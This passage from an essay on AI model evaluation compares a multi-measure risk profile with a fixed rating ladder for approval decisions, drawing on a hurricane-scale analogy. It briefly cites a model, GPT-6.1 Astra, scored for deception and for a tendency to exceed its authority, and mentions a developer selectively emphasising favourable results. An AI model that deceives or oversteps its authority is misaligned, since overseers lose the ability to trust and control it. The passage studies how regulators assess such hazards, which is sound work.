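A profile would show the missing hazard, but it leaves more judgement to the reader. Two officials could both read the results for GPT-6.1 Astra correctly and still disagree, with one approving it for its persistence and the other rejecting it for its deception. A developer would prefer approval, and could emphasise whichever measures supported it. With a ladder, people settle such trade-offs in advance.

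Discretion is sometimes worthwhile despite this drawback. An official who sees a model's full profile can respond to an unusual combination that the rule writers didn't consider, such as high persistence together with a tendency to exceed its authority. But the official may also be less consistent than a poor rule.

Mistakes in a common scale are easier to find than mistakes in individual judgments, because everyone receives the same rating. Researchers were able to regrade the hurricanes that reached land from 1996 to 2018 and see that 31 per cent would be at least two categories higher on the new scale. If each household had weighed wind, surge and rain for itself, researchers would have had to ask people how they had decided.
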